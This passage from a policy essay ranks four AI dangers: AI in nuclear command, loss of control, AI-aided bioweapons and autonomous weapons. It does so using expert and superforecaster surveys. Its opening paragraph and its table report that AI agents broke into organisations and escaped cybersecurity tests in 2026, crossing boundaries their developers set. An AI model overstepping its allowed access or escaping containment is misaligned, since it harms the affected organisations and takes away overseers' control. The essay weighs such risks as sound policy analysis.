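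Events in 2026 made the warning less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These incidents killed nobody and are weak evidence about extinction, but they show that agents have crossed boundaries their developers set. There is no comparable public evidence about AI in NC3.

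AI could also help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards. A company has commercial reasons to play down such a risk, so the precaution deserves attention. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the disease.

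Autonomous conventional weapons are nearest to causing harm today, though most of the evidence comes from AI that recommends targets to people. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* cites reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with such systems. An AI-aided strike on the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza in October 2023 killed at least 126 people, according to Common Dreams. AI's role in the strike on the school in Minab is less certain, because the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI.

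States have done more about autonomous weapons than about AI in nuclear command. Bruun and colleagues record that the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and called for work towards future negotiations. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose that resolution, although they opposed Resolution 80/23.

The table compares the four gaps. Its entries are judgements, and the ones on likelihood are the least certain.

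| Question | AI in NC3 | Loss of control | Biological weapons | Autonomous conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Hundreds of millions of deaths; billions if famine follows | Extinction, if the most serious warnings are right | A pandemic that kills millions or more | Many thousands of deaths in a war; far more if it turns nuclear |
| Likelihood that AI causes it | Unknown; no public case of AI causing a nuclear alarm | Disputed; agents have escaped tests, without mass casualties | Uncertain; Anthropic could not rule out serious help from a 2025 model | High for smaller harms; AI already assists lethal strikes |
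| Can people reverse it? | Not after launch; minutes to act before it | Developers contained the agents in 2026; more capable ones might resist | Not fully once a disease spreads, though vaccines and isolation help | Commanders can withdraw a weapon, but not undo its strikes |
| Present rules | Political pledges and a non-binding resolution | EU duties on developers of the most capable models; no global treaty | A treaty bans the weapons, without inspections; EU duties on AI developers | Humanitarian law governs their use; no dedicated treaty |
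| Effect of a new rule | Small for the launch decision; larger for early warning, but hard to verify | Potentially large if the leading countries took part | Potentially large, since governments can regulate AI and gene-synthesis companies | Moderate; it could restrict attacks on people but would be hard to verify |

### Which judgements change the ranking

AI in NC3 ranks first by severity only for someone who discounts the risk of extinction from losing control of AI. Discounting that risk is defensible because nuclear explosions are established physics, while a hostile superintelligence is still only predicted. Someone who takes the prediction seriously would rank loss of control first, and by a wide margin if they also care about future generations.

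Estimating expected harm also requires probabilities. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert saw a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster saw a 1% chance. Those figures cover every route to nuclear war. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the respondents thought tension between Russia and NATO was the most likely source.

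*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of an older forecasting tournament that used the same threshold for every danger, so the dangers can be compared. Participants estimated the chance that each one would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

| Danger | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
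| AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |

AI in NC3 accounts for only part of the nuclear figure. On the superforecasters' numbers, it would have to cause more than half of the risk of nuclear catastrophe to match the risk from AI in general. On the experts' numbers, it could not match that risk even if it caused every nuclear war. The comparison is somewhat biased against the claim, because the AI figure includes misuse as well as loss of control. The forecasts also date from 2022, before today's models and military uses. But since most paths to nuclear war start with a political crisis, a share above half seems unlikely.

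For a reader who thinks loss of control is very improbable, the main comparison is with biological weapons, and it is closer. If AI accounts for half of the risk from engineered pathogens, AI in NC3 would have to cause about a tenth of the nuclear risk to match it on the superforecasters' numbers, or about a fifth on the experts'. Both shares are possible. Autonomous conventional weapons rank lower because this measure counts only enormous catastrophes, but they could rank first for someone who gives more weight to deaths that are already happening.

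In the survey reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts thought fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, from 5% to 4%, and superforecasters thought they would cut it by 10%, from 1% to 0.9%. Such reviews and a crisis communications network scored highest of the six policies in the survey, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*. A treaty confined to AI would address fewer causes of accidents than a fail-safe review does, so it would probably reduce the risk less unless AI has become a leading cause.

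Experts have been more optimistic about biological safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached expert-level skill at certain virology tasks, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The death threshold is a hundred times lower than in the nuclear survey, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the safeguards were expected to cut the AI-raised risk by nearly three-quarters. Governments could also require them by ordinary law, without asking a rival to open its command centre to inspection.

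On this evidence, a binding rule on AI in NC3 is unlikely to offer the greatest benefit of any new AI rule. But the narrow promise that only humans will decide on a launch needs few participants, no inspections and almost no money. Even if it lowered the risk only slightly, it could do more good per hour of diplomacy than a better rule that takes ten years to negotiate.
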